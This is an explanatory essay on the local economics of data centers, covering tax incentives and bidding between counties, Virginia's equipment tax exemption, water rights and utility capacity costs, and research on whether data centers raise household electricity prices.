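Suppose two counties have equally good sites, and each would clear $40 million a year at full tax rates. Residents of either county would accept the noise and traffic for $10 million a year. The counties will undercut each other until one offers the company a rebate of nearly $30 million a year. The winning county is left with barely more than the $10 million its residents needed, and the company keeps nearly all the rest.

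If the first county's site can connect to the grid a year sooner, that might be worth $120 million to the developer. Its rival's rebate of $30 million a year is worth about $114 million over five years at a 10 percent discount rate. The first county could therefore charge full tax and still win, provided the landowner hadn't already taken the value of the early connection. Loudoun may be able to collect so much because it has fiber and a large cluster of data centers, while a rural county that offers mainly open land has many competitors.

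Secrecy puts counties at a disadvantage when they compete for a data center. The company knows every county's offer, but each county knows only its own and whatever the company chooses to reveal about the others. Residents often know even less. QOSHE's *The data centers* (2026) reports that an economic development board in Clark County, Arkansas, voted to sell a 991-acre site with utilities in place to an unnamed data center buyer for $11.4 million. That is about $11,500 an acre for a project worth at least $1 billion. The price may be fair for rural Arkansas, but the public can't tell whether the buyer had a serious alternative.

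Counties can also overbid by mistake. When several of them guess how much a project will bring in, the most optimistic one tends to make the highest offer. Economists call this the *winner's curse*.

### Virginia's exemption

States compete too, mostly by exempting equipment from sales tax. To qualify in Virginia, an operator generally has to invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* says the state originally expected the exemption to cost about $1.54 million a year. By fiscal 2025, the annual cost was about $1.6 billion.

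Operators themselves reported saving $1.94 billion that year. Their figure includes local sales taxes, which probably explains most of the difference. The savings equal 5.9 percent of the equipment's price, while Loudoun's property tax takes about 6.2 percent of that price over five years. The exemption therefore saves operators nearly as much as the county's equipment tax collects.

Virginia's Department of Taxation estimates that investments made in fiscal 2025 will bring in $3.07 billion of tax over five years, with $2.08 billion going to local governments and $0.99 billion to the state. The state gets back about 51 cents for each dollar of tax the companies save. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that the state's legislative auditors had earlier put the return at 48 cents. Taxpayers across Virginia are therefore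 paying to attract data centers whose property taxes go mainly to a few counties.

Over five years, the department's figures don't support opponents' claim that the exemption costs much more than the property taxes data centers generate (Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). But the department's estimate of the benefit depends heavily on how many data centers would have come anyway. It assumes, based on the legislative auditors' figure, that 90 percent of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. Based on its totals for fiscal 2024 and 2025, state and local governments together gain revenue only if that share is above about 75 percent, and the state alone loses money even at 100 percent.

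There is some reason to doubt the 90 percent figure. In a Brookings Institution brief, *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Bahar and Wright put state incentives at about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, the large facilities that companies like Amazon and Google build for themselves. They conclude that power, land and fiber determine where these facilities go. For colocation data centers, which rent space to other companies, they put the share at 62 percent. The 2 percent figure makes 90 percent hard to accept for sites with scarce power, although a small tax break could still decide between two otherwise equal sites.

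In 2026, Virginia's lawmakers considered ending the exemption but kept it and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity. The tax runs from July 2026 to June 2028 and can raise at most $600 million a year, less than a third of what the exemption saved operators in fiscal 2025. For the 100-megawatt project, the new tax would be about $78,000 per megawatt a year, while the exemption saves about $304,000.

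Most of the electricity tax revenue will come from data centers in Loudoun and Prince William, but some will go to places such as Arlington and Alexandria to help close transit deficits (Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*). Tony Howard, who heads Loudoun's chamber of commerce, called the tax "a troubling message" to employers considering Virginia (Howard). State senator Creigh Deeds took the opposite view, telling SWVA Today that if localities want data centers, "localities are going to have to incentivize them." A legislative committee is due to recommend further changes by December 15.

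Georgia and Oklahoma have also been reconsidering their incentives, and Texas governor Greg Abbott has proposed ending his state's sales tax exemption. A state that ends its incentives alone risks losing projects to its neighbors. If Texas and Virginia, which both have very large numbers of data centers, ended their exemptions together, companies would find it harder to win concessions from one by threatening to build in the other.

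### Clarksville's bonds

On December 1, 2026, voters in the small town of Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that Serverfarm is building there (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The town isn't spending $55 billion of its own money.

In July, the city council approved one ordinance allowing $50 billion of bonds for equipment and improvements and another allowing $5 billion for land. The city will lease the property to two companies, which will make payments in lieu of taxes. Residents collected 425 signatures on each ordinance to force a vote, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

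In a typical deal of this kind, the company or its lenders buy the bonds. The city uses the money to acquire the property, and the company's lease payments pay off the bonds. Because the city legally owns the property, the company makes a smaller, negotiated payment instead of paying ordinary property tax. The interest on Clarksville's bonds is taxable, so cheap borrowing is unlikely to be the main reason for the deal.

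The bonds effectively limit how much property the company can put under this arrangement. The limit is more than eight times the project's reported $6.6 billion cost, which could leave room for expansion and several generations of chips. The town's gain depends mainly on the negotiated payment. If the project were taxed like the one in the ledger above and the payment were set at half the normal tax, the host would give up about $210,000 per megawatt a year.

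Serverfarm began construction before the council acted. One resident saw crews clearing a wooded hillside in January (Platt (2026), in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*). In principle, the early start strengthened the town's position, because the company had already spent money on a site it couldn't move. However, the ballot covered only the financing. Voters could accept or reject the council's deal but had no way to ask for a higher payment.

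### Jobs, pay and house prices

Governments often justify tax breaks by saying that data centers benefit the wider local economy. Three recent studies try to measure that benefit. This is hard because companies choose places that were already growing, so a simple comparison with other counties overstates the benefit.

Bahar and Wright compare places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. They use about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects. In the decade after the first large data center opened, employment in data processing rose 56 percent, but from a small base. The total gain was roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages didn't change, and home prices rose 2 to 5 percent.

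In an earlier version, *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright compared host counties with a weighted mix of counties that never got a data center and found that wages rose 3 to 4 percent. The wage gain disappeared when they changed the comparison and enlarged the sample. Canceled projects are probably a better match, although there were only 52, and some may have failed because of local problems that also affected jobs.

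*The economic impact of data centers*, a Georgia Tech paper by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, finds larger gains. When a data center opens, employment in its county rises about 3.5 percent and wages 5 percent. But the gains are concentrated in metropolitan counties, which have the contractors and suppliers data centers need. Rural counties saw a small drop in unemployment but no measurable growth in jobs or businesses. If this is right, rural counties should be especially reluctant to give up tax revenue, because it may be their main benefit.

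Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, try to isolate data center growth unrelated to a county's own prospects. They predict where data centers would go from two older facts about each county, its distance from long-haul fiber and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, and combine these with the growth of data centers abroad. A 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue raised total employment by 3.9 percent between 1995 and 2020. It also left house prices roughly 8 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, based on average price growth over the period.

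The employment result is fragile. When Alvarez and colleagues compare only counties in the same state, the estimated gain falls to 2.6 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Another version of their model implies that having any data center raises employment by about 19 percent, which is hard to believe when data processing accounts for less than 1 percent of jobs. Counties with good fiber and many college graduates probably grew for other reasons too. In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both predictors with measures of how cheaply companies could lay fiber and where they could connect to it. They still find employment gains and report that the new measures don't predict growth before the data center boom.

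The finding on house prices is better supported, since it holds in comparisons within states and Bahar and Wright also find an increase. At Loudoun's average assessed home value of $735,800, a rise of 2 to 5 percent is about $15,000 to $37,000. Homeowners who sell and move somewhere cheaper can keep that gain. Those who stay gain home equity but may owe more property tax. Landlords also gain, while renters and first-time buyers face higher costs.

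Lower property taxes can have the same effect. If buyers expected Rizer's $3,531 annual saving to last indefinitely and discounted it at 8 percent a year, they would pay about $44,000 more for the average home. People who already owned homes when the tax rate fell would get most of the benefit, because later buyers would pay for the saving upfront in the price of the home. Those buyers would also bear the loss if data center revenue fell and Loudoun had to raise the rate again.

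## Who gains from water rights and water supply

Even in a dry region with few other sources, owners of water gain mainly when a data center project can't get a permit without it. Water costs a developer very little compared with electricity, and a developer who finds it too expensive can cool with air. When a permit does depend on the water, there is still a limit to what its owners can demand.

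### Who can sell water

Many data centers buy water from a city or county utility. The utility holds the rights or permits, treats the water and delivers it through its pipes. Most Americans get their water from public utilities, which have no shareholders and generally set prices to cover costs. A city can still gain by asking the data center for something else in return for service, such as a new pipeline. If the city promises too much water, its other customers may run short or have to pay for new supplies.

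In most western states, the first person to put water to use has the first claim to it, a rule called *prior appropriation*. In a drought, someone with a right from 1890 can take the full amount before someone with a right from 1950 gets any. Owners can usually sell a right separately from the land if the state finds that the transfer won't harm other users. Farmers can often sell only the water their crops consumed, because people downstream depend on what runs off the fields.

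That limit matters because data centers evaporate 70 to 90 percent of the water they take, compared with an average of 12 percent for public water supplies, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026). A site that evaporates 1,000 acre-feet a year (326 million gallons) would need all the water consumed by about 330 acres of crops, assuming three acre-feet per acre. The farmer gets paid for giving up the water, but farm workers and local suppliers don't.

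Eastern states traditionally let everyone who owns land along a river make reasonable use of its water, and the owners share any shortage. Owners generally can't sell this right without the land, so there is little trade in water itself. Many of these states, including Georgia, now also require permits for large withdrawals. If a state permits too much, users downstream run short.

In Texas, landowners own the groundwater under their property. They can pump it or sell it even if doing so dries up a neighbor's well, although local districts limit pumping in much of the state. An owner above a large aquifer may have plenty of water to sell, but so do the neighbors, which keeps the price down.

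### What water is worth to a data center

Suppose the 100-megawatt project from earlier sections runs at full capacity all year. If its cooling system evaporates a lot of water, it might use 1.8 liters for each kilowatt-hour of computing:

100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 1.8 liters ≈ 1.58 billion liters,

or about 417 million gallons.

A recent billing dispute in Fayette County, Georgia, suggests a water price of about $5 per thousand gallons. The data center company QTS used nearly 30 million gallons before the county billed it, according to *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026). The Citizen's *Behind Fayette's QTS Water Controversy* puts the overdue bill at roughly $147,000, charged at a construction rate about double what households pay.

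At $5, the project's water would cost $2.1 million a year. Its electricity, including power for cooling, would cost about $66 million at Modo Energy's grid price. Water would make up about 0.25 percent of the total cost of owning and running the project.

Most data centers use less water than this. Andy Masley, a blogger who argues that concern about AI's water use is greatly exaggerated, says US data centers used about 50 million gallons a day on site in 2023. Akinade and colleagues estimate that these data centers used 177 to 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. These figures imply an average of about 0.4 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the project would use 93 million gallons, which would cost less than $500,000.

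Air cooling, also called dry cooling, limits what a water supplier can charge because it uses almost no water, though it uses more electricity. If the extra power equals 10 percent of the computing load, the project would spend $5.8 million more on electricity and save 417 million gallons of water. It would therefore pay at most about $14 per thousand gallons for water, ignoring any difference in equipment costs.

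The limit is higher if the developer can't get more power. With a fixed 114 megawatts from the grid, dry cooling would leave only 92 megawatts for computing instead of 100. On the terms IREN got from Microsoft, losing those 8 megawatts would cost the developer about $14.5 million a year, which raises the limit to $35 per thousand gallons. At $20 million of revenue per megawatt, the limit would be about $230.

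Even $14 per thousand gallons is about $4,500 per acre-foot of water, much more than most farmers could earn by growing crops with it. But a developer who can buy from dozens of farms will probably pay close to what the water is worth for farming.

The host government has more to gain from tax than from selling water. At Loudoun's tax rates, the project would pay about $42 million a year in tax, or $100 for every thousand gallons it uses. A county that controls its own water could supply it for free and still gain, but a separate water authority may receive none of the tax.

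### Pipes and plants for the hottest day

Water utilities have to build for the day of highest demand. Many data centers cool mostly with outside air and evaporate water only in hot weather, so they need far more water on that day than on average. Akinade and colleagues estimate that these data centers' peak use is 6 to more than 30 times their average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for other customers. They also estimate that, across ten US sites, evaporation at a single data center would take between 0.2 and 134 percent of the local utility's peak-day capacity.

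A price per gallon may not cover the cost of serving such a customer. If the 100-megawatt project used the national average of 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour, it would need about 250,000 gallons on a typical day. If its use rose to six times that on the hottest day, it would need 1.5 million gallons. Newton County's *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024) lists a cost of $125 million for expanding a Georgia treatment plant by 14.5 million gallons a day, or $8.60 per gallon of daily capacity. At that rate, capacity for the project's peak would cost about $13 million.

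Interest on a $13 million loan at 5 percent is about $650,000 a year. At $5 per thousand gallons, the project would pay $460,000 a year for all its water. Other customers would have to cover the difference and repay the loan.

The utility could avoid this by charging the developer for the capacity upfront. For a developer spending $3.8 billion on buildings and chips, $13 million is a small expense, and some companies have paid more. Masley reports in *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use* that Microsoft put about $31 million into a system to recycle cooling water in Quincy, Washington, and agreed to invest $40 million to $42 million in wastewater capacity in Goodyear, Arizona.

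Buyers with money can't always get water quickly, though. Akinade and colleagues report that Lebanon, Indiana, expects to take six years to expand its water system enough to fully supply a Meta campus. Until then, anyone nearby with spare water could earn a quasi-rent.

### Google in The Dalles

The Dalles is a city of about 16,000 people on the Columbia River in Oregon. Google's share of the city's water rose from 12 percent in 2012 to a third in 2024, according to OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). Google used 355 million gallons there in 2021 (Fortune, 2026).

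The Columbia could supply much more than that. Akinade and colleagues estimate that a 250-megawatt data center there would take a negligible share of the available flow even in a drought. But the city relies on smaller streams and wells, according to Columbia Gorge News, so its water rights, storage and treatment plant limit its supply.

Google also owned water rights that had belonged to an aluminum smelter. In 2021 it offered to transfer them to the city and pay the standard rate for city water, according to OPB (2021). Google's presentation *Google's Investment Helps Secure The Dalles' Water Future* (2026) puts the rights at more than 100 million gallons a year and the company's investment in the city's water system at $28 million. Google also drilled wells for a system that stores surplus winter water underground for use in summer. The system was completed in October 2025, according to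 Townsend's *A new water infrastructure project is increasing water security in Oregon* (2025).

The deal looks good for both sides. The city got water rights and new equipment, and Google got a water supply for its expansion for less than the cost of one megawatt of AI data center capacity.

Household bills are still going up. The city's 2024 water plan forecasts that residential rates will rise 99 percent by 2036, according to OPB (2026), which corrected its earlier figure of 7 percent. Masley argues that Google has lowered bills because its payments allowed the city to raise rates by 7.3 percent instead of 23 percent, though the 7.3 percent covers only the 2025 increase, the first in ten years.

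It is hard to say how much of the 99 percent increase is due to Google, but old equipment probably explains most of it, with Google's growth adding to the increase and its payments offsetting some of it. The city plans a $259 million rebuild, including about $88 million to replace and expand a treatment plant with parts that are 75 years old, according to Columbia Community Connection. City officials say they would have to replace the plant and the main pipelines even without Google. That would explain replacing the plant but not expanding it, since most of the growth in demand is likely to come from industry, mainly Google. The city is also preparing to spend more on wastewater treatment as Google opens two new buildings, Columbia Gorge News reports.

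### Tucson's refusal

Project Blue, a proposed data center complex near Tucson, Arizona, hadn't been built when the dispute over it took place, so it can't have caused any past rise in water rates. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted to build outside the city limits and needed Tucson to annex the land before it could get city water. Beale offered to pay for a pipeline to bring treated wastewater to the site, but would have used drinking water until the pipeline was ready. In August 2025, after large protests, the city council unanimously refused to annex the land.

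Beale then switched to an air-cooled design that needs little water and went ahead without the city. Tucson kept its water but lost the pipeline and much of its influence over the project. Google also switched to air cooling for a planned data center in Uruguay after a severe drought and opposition to the center's expected use of about 2 million gallons of water a day, according to Akinade and colleagues.

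People disagree about how much data centers strain Arizona's water supply. Masley cites an estimate that all the state's data centers would use 905 million gallons in 2025, while golf courses in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, use 29 billion a year. Akinade and colleagues report that demand from data centers around Phoenix already exceeds what is sustainable in a drought. Masley's annual totals don't show what happens in a dry summer. The drought estimate is based on local streamflow, but Phoenix also gets water from reservoirs and a canal from the Colorado River.

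### Newton County's rising rates

Meta has two data center sites in and around Newton County, east of Atlanta. *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* (Tan, The New York Times, 2025) reported that local water rates would rise 33 percent in two years, compared with the usual 2 percent a year. The head of the county's water and sewerage authority told Tan that Meta used about 10 percent of the county's water.

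That 10 percent probably refers only to the authority's own customers. Newton County puts the two sites' water use in 2025 at 0.4 million to 0.5 million gallons a day, or 2 to 3 percent of the whole system's 17 million to 21 million. The system also serves several cities and part of a neighboring county.

The treatment plant expansion gives a rough way to estimate Meta's effect on rates. In its higher forecast, the county expected Meta to use 1 million gallons a day by 2030, about 7 percent of the new capacity. Even if the whole 33 percent rate increase went toward the expansion, Meta would account for only about 2 percentage points of it. If Meta's peak were six times its current average, it would need about a fifth of the new capacity and account for about 7 points of the increase.

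The county had other reasons to build. Part of the expansion replaces a plant from 1947. The drug company Takeda expected to need 1 million gallons a day, and the carmaker Rivian up to 4.1 million, though Rivian later delayed its factory. Masley notes that the authority's budget documents give Meta's second campus as a reason to keep building quickly, but also mention high inflation. He puts the average household's water and sewer bill at $85.10 a month in 2025 and $111.08 in 2029, a 31 percent increase over four years instead of two.

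Federal taxpayers may bear much of the cost. The Covington News' *Newton County receives $212 million grant to renovate water and sewerage systems* reported that the grant would cover nearly all of a $216.4 million program that included the treatment plant. But a 2024 public notice in The Covington News listed a state revolving fund as the plant's funding source. Such funds mostly make loans, which customers repay through their bills.

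Tan reported that the county was on track for a water deficit by 2030, which matches the county's high forecast. The low forecast, based partly on metered use, has no deficit until 2045, so the county may run short later than Tan reported. But nine companies had applied to build data centers in the county, some asking for as much as 6 million gallons a day, which could bring the deficit sooner.

Neighbors who rely on private wells may have the most to lose. Beverly and Jeff Morris, who live 1,000 feet from Meta's site, told Tan that their taps ran dry after construction began. They have spent $5,000 on the problem and can't afford $25,000 for a new well. Meta says its data center is unlikely to have affected the groundwater, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency has promised to look into reports of dirty wells, according to WSB-TV. If construction stirred up sediment, as Jeff Morris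 suspects, the damage doesn't depend on how much water the data center uses. Charging Meta more for water wouldn't compensate the couple.

### Selling treated wastewater

Cities can also sell treated wastewater, which they would otherwise release into a river or spread on land. Treated wastewater has few other buyers, so a city can gain even at a low price. The sale also saves drinking water for other customers.

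However, cleaning wastewater well enough for industry can be expensive. Newton County's water and sewerage authority is building a plant to recycle 2.1 million gallons a day for nearby industries. The county estimates that adding another 3.4 million gallons a day would cost $71 million. That is $21 per gallon of daily capacity, more than twice the cost of expanding the drinking water plant. Some of that expense is unavoidable because the authority has to treat the wastewater anyway. A fair price would cover the additional treatment and the pipes.

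People downstream can lose water they depend on when a city stops releasing it. In 1989 Arizona's Supreme Court let Phoenix-area cities sell treated wastewater to a nuclear plant despite objections from downstream users. Data centers can also pass water on to others. In Umatilla and Hermiston, Oregon, Amazon returns up to about 96 percent of its cooling water to farmers for free, according to Masley.

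### Secrecy and disclosure

A city can't set a sensible price for capacity if it doesn't know how much a data center will need. Officials in The Dalles knew how much Google's would need, but they had signed a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from telling residents. When a local newspaper requested Google's water figures, the city sued to keep them secret. Fortune reports that Google paid for the lawsuit, in which the city argued that the figures were a trade secret.

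Some applicants in Newton County hid their names from the public. The county's forecast also includes 2.5 million gallons a day for a development listed as "Project Lighthouse," two and a half times what the county expected Meta to use by 2030. If that development is another data center, data centers account for much more of the planned growth than Meta alone does.

Georgia requires developers of very large projects to submit water estimates for a regional review. An environmental group used these records to find one data center whose developer wanted 9 million gallons a day. But the state paused the reviews for several months, and at least one county considered a data center without a water estimate during that time, according to News From The States' *Data center ‘gold rush’ pits local officials’ hunt for new revenue*.

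In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required data centers to report their water use to their suppliers. Akinade and colleagues report that, as of 2025, no jurisdiction had created a water permit specifically for data centers.

Disclosure can also help the industry. After seven public records requests, the City of Hillsboro, Oregon, released *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026), which shows that data centers used only 1.76 percent of the city's water in 2025. Without figures like these, researchers must rely on broader totals. Alvarez and colleagues find lasting increases in public water withdrawals where data centers grow, but those totals also include water for new homes and other businesses.

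Metered figures can prevent overbuilding too. Newton County first forecast that Meta's sites would eventually need 1.4 million gallons a day, then cut that to about 0.4 million after checking recent use. At the unit cost of the county's plant expansion, capacity for the extra million gallons a day would cost almost $9 million. An annual total wouldn't be enough to plan for the hottest day, so a useful disclosure rule would also make each data center report its peak daily use.

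## Whether data centers raise or lower other customers' bills

Plant owners and utility shareholders can gain from data centers at nobody else's expense if the data centers pay all the costs they add. But if household bills rise, households are paying for part of that gain. Researchers disagree about which has happened in the United States. A team mainly from an electricity industry institute finds that data centers lowered household prices between 2015 and 2024, while a team at MIT finds that they raised them between 2010 and 2024.

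### When growth makes electricity cheaper

Much of a utility's spending, such as on lines and substations, doesn't depend on how much electricity its customers use. A new customer who uses equipment that would otherwise sit idle helps pay for it, so everyone else can pay less.

Data centers make fuller use of the wires that serve them than homes do because they run day and night. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy E3, puts a data center's average use at 80 to 90 percent of its peak, compared with 30 to 40 percent for homes. Each megawatt of wire capacity therefore delivers at least twice as much electricity in a year to a data center as to homes.

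The average price falls when each unit of new load costs less to serve than the current average. If C is the utility's total cost, Q is its sales, and ΔC and ΔQ are the amounts added, the condition is

ΔC / ΔQ < C / Q.

Suppose a utility sells 100 units of electricity for $10 billion, or $100 million a unit, and a data center adds 10 units. If serving it costs $0.8 billion, the new average price is

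$10.8 billion / 110 = $98.2 million,

a fall of 1.8 percent. If serving it costs $1.3 billion, the average becomes $102.7 million, a rise of 2.7 percent.

But the average price can be misleading, because utilities usually charge large customers less than households. Suppose the data center that costs $0.8 billion to serve negotiates a bill of $0.7 billion. The average price still falls 1.8 percent, but the other customers have to cover $10.1 billion, 1 percent more than before. By contrast, a data center that costs $1.3 billion to serve and pays all of it raises the average price without adding to other bills. Household prices are therefore more useful evidence than average prices.

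A data center can also raise other customers' bills by pushing up the wholesale price of power. Suppose the utility spends half of its $10 billion on power at the market price, and the data center's demand raises that price by 7 percent. The utility then pays $350 million more for power that its existing customers were already using, and that money goes to the owners of existing plants. Even if the data center costs only $0.8 billion to serve, the utility's total cost is $11.15 billion, and the average price rises 1.4 percent instead of falling 1.8 percent. A utility that owns all its plants avoids this cost, although it may have to run its most expensive plants more often.

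### Evidence that growth has lowered prices

In the second half of the 20th century, US electricity demand grew and inflation-adjusted prices fell. From 2019 to 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew than in states where it didn't, according to Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. Bertolacini and colleagues say the main reason was that utilities spread their fixed costs over more sales. PJM was an exception, according to another E3 report, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026).

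A pattern like this doesn't show that growth made electricity cheaper. Data center companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, and high prices may drive other customers away. California's prices rose nearly 40 percent between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfires, and few data centers went there relative to the state's electricity demand.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) tries to separate the effect of data centers on bills from coincidence. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded mostly by the electricity industry, and the third works at Watershed, a climate software company. They use data on residential electricity sales and revenue in the 48 contiguous states from 2015 to 2024, when companies added 21.3 gigawatts of data centers there, not counting cryptocurrency mines.

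Watten and colleagues need an *instrumental variable*, something that brought more data centers to some states but had no other effect on electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that federal officials planned for each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables often follow interstates, and data centers need fiber. The researchers first predict each state's data center capacity from its planned highways, population and economic output, then test whether states with more predicted capacity have lower residential prices.

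They find that residential prices fell by about 0.4 percent for each 10 percent increase in data center capacity, and calculate that data centers cut the average household's rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. That calculation applies an estimate based on all ten years of data to the last five. Their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large and implies a fall of about 2.7 percent. They find no effect when they look only at year-to-year changes, which they take as a sign that the savings build up slowly.

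Highway length is also a weak predictor of where data centers went. The F statistic, which measures the predictor's strength, is 7.9 in the main estimate, and economists usually want at least 10. Watten and colleagues use a test that allows for weak instruments. It still rules out a price increase, but the range is wide, with prices falling by 1.4 to 12.1 percent when capacity doubles. For 2019 to 2024, the F statistic is 21.6 and the range narrows to a fall of 0.6 to 3.4 percent.

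A bigger problem is that the 1947 plan never changes, so the method can't compare a state with its own past. It has to compare states within a region, so Virginia is compared with North and South Carolina. California, Florida, New York and Texas are each their own region and therefore add almost nothing to the estimate. Losing Texas matters because it has so many data centers.

States with a lot of planned highway may also have cheap electricity for reasons unrelated to data centers. If so, their prices should already have been low before the data centers arrived. A useful test would be whether the highway plan also predicts low prices in, say, 2005.

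When Watten and colleagues compare each state with itself over time and leave out the highway plan, they find prices only 0.3 percent lower when data center capacity doubles. This estimate is open to the problem they were trying to avoid, because companies may have picked states where prices were about to fall. Their results are decent evidence that household prices in host states didn't rise much faster than prices nearby through 2024, but much weaker evidence that data centers saved households 6 percent.

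Watten and colleagues also looked for signs that growth in business demand pushes costs onto households. Within a state, a 10 percent increase in sales to businesses was associated with residential prices about 1 percent lower. EPRI's summary of the work, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), presents this as no evidence of cost shifting. But the figure is a correlation across all kinds of businesses, so it can't show whether households lose from the confidential data center contracts that Martin and Peskoe criticize.

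### Evidence that growth has raised prices

The MIT team's *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual utilities instead of whole states. It links the arrival of data centers from 2010 to 2024 to utilities' prices, investments and dealings with regulators. A version revised in October finds that a data center's arrival raises average retail rates by 2.7 percent and residential rates by 2.1 percent.

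The average increase is 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities. It is smaller at publicly owned utilities, and cooperatives show no increase, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The average US household paid 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, so a 2.1 percent increase is a little under 0.4 cents, or almost $4 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The 2.1 percent is best read as the effect on a utility that gets a data center. It would overstate the effect on the national average because many utilities have none.

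Meeks and colleagues also find that utilities invest more after a data center arrives and that their authorized rate bases grow, which supports the case that utility shareholders gain. The lack of any increase at cooperatives is also consistent with this, because cooperatives have no outside shareholders who profit from building.

But ownership may be only part of the explanation. Price effects are also larger in states that broke up their utilities and buy power on wholesale markets. Investor-owned utilities in those states may be passing on higher market prices, which would benefit plant owners more than the utilities' shareholders. Price effects are smaller where the grid becomes more fully used, which is consistent with the condition for falling prices.

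A third study, described in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026), finds a smaller effect on households. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, examined 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimate that the data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour and residential prices by $1.70, which is $1.70 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. These increases account for 15 percent of the rise in industrial prices over the period and 4 percent of the rise in residential prices.

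The authors took no research funding from the companies they discuss, but Netessine was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, and one of their findings favors companies like Amazon. Data centers owned by the largest technology companies had no discernible effect on prices, while colocation centers, which rent out space, raised them. This may be because the largest companies negotiate contracts under which they pay for more of the equipment they need. They may also be better at finding sites with spare capacity.

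They also found that residential prices rose less where the utility's equipment was already heavily used. This is harder to explain, because if spare capacity makes growth cheap, prices should have risen more at those utilities. Perhaps those utilities tend to have long experience serving factories, as experience with large industrial customers was also associated with smaller increases.

Studies of single places have also tended to find small effects so far. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) reports that a Rutgers team's answer for residential bills in October 2026 was "mostly not yet." The New Jersey State Policy Lab, part of Rutgers, paid for the work. Beer and colleagues mention a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in rates after a county got its first data center.

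### How wholesale prices reach households

In *Processing Power*, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas economists Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) ran a model of the country's power plants with and without data centers to measure the effect on wholesale electricity prices. In their October revision, they estimate that data centers raised the average US wholesale price in 2025 by 6.9 percent and the price in northern Virginia by 15 percent. They expect the national effect to reach 12.3 percent by 2028.

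The model calculates the running cost of every coal, gas and oil unit from its fuel use, fuel prices, maintenance and pollution permits. For each hour, it finds the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand and sets the price at the cost of one more megawatt-hour. When the data centers are removed, some expensive plants no longer need to run, so the price falls. The October version divides the country into 23 regional markets that trade electricity over transmission lines of limited capacity.

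About half of the extra money plant owners receive is a transfer to plants whose costs were already below the market price, and the rest covers the cost of producing more electricity. This is some of the best evidence that data centers create rent for existing plants outside PJM's capacity auction.

The estimates depend partly on guesses about how much power data centers use. When Kay and colleagues published the first version in March, about a third of the data centers in their source had no reported power capacity, and there was no public data on how much power any of them used. The model also keeps the same power plants when it removes the data centers. Without data centers, owners might have closed more old plants, in which case prices would have fallen by less than the model implies.

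Household bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices. Dallas Fed researchers estimate that energy makes up about half of a typical retail price, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *One monthly bill Americans can’t avoid is quietly surging*. If utilities passed on the full 6.9 percent wholesale increase, retail prices would rise by about 3.4 percent.

Spreading fixed costs over more customers would offset some of that increase. Data centers used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024. If they paid a proportional share of the fixed costs that make up the other half of the retail price, and added nothing to those costs, everyone else's bills would be about 2.2 percent lower than otherwise, leaving a net increase of a little over 1 percent. The real saving is probably smaller, because large data centers pay little toward the local wires that serve homes and often need new equipment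 of their own. This rough estimate also excludes capacity payments, of which the market monitor attributes $29.4 billion to data centers over four PJM auctions.

Actual market prices point in the same direction as the model. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California studied 55 pricing zones in four wholesale markets, including PJM and Texas. *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, reports that the arrival of a data center was associated with a price increase of $3.44 per megawatt-hour. Most of the increase came from the cost of energy itself, and less from congestion on the lines.

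### A forecast for Texas

Increases could be much larger in Texas if developers build everything they have announced. Researchers at Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal lab, modeled 371 announced projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030 (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*).

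They find that these projects would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to residential costs from May to October, when demand is high. That is $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly ten times the effect that Rana and colleagues estimate for 2020 to 2025. Wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and new transmission for 32 percent.

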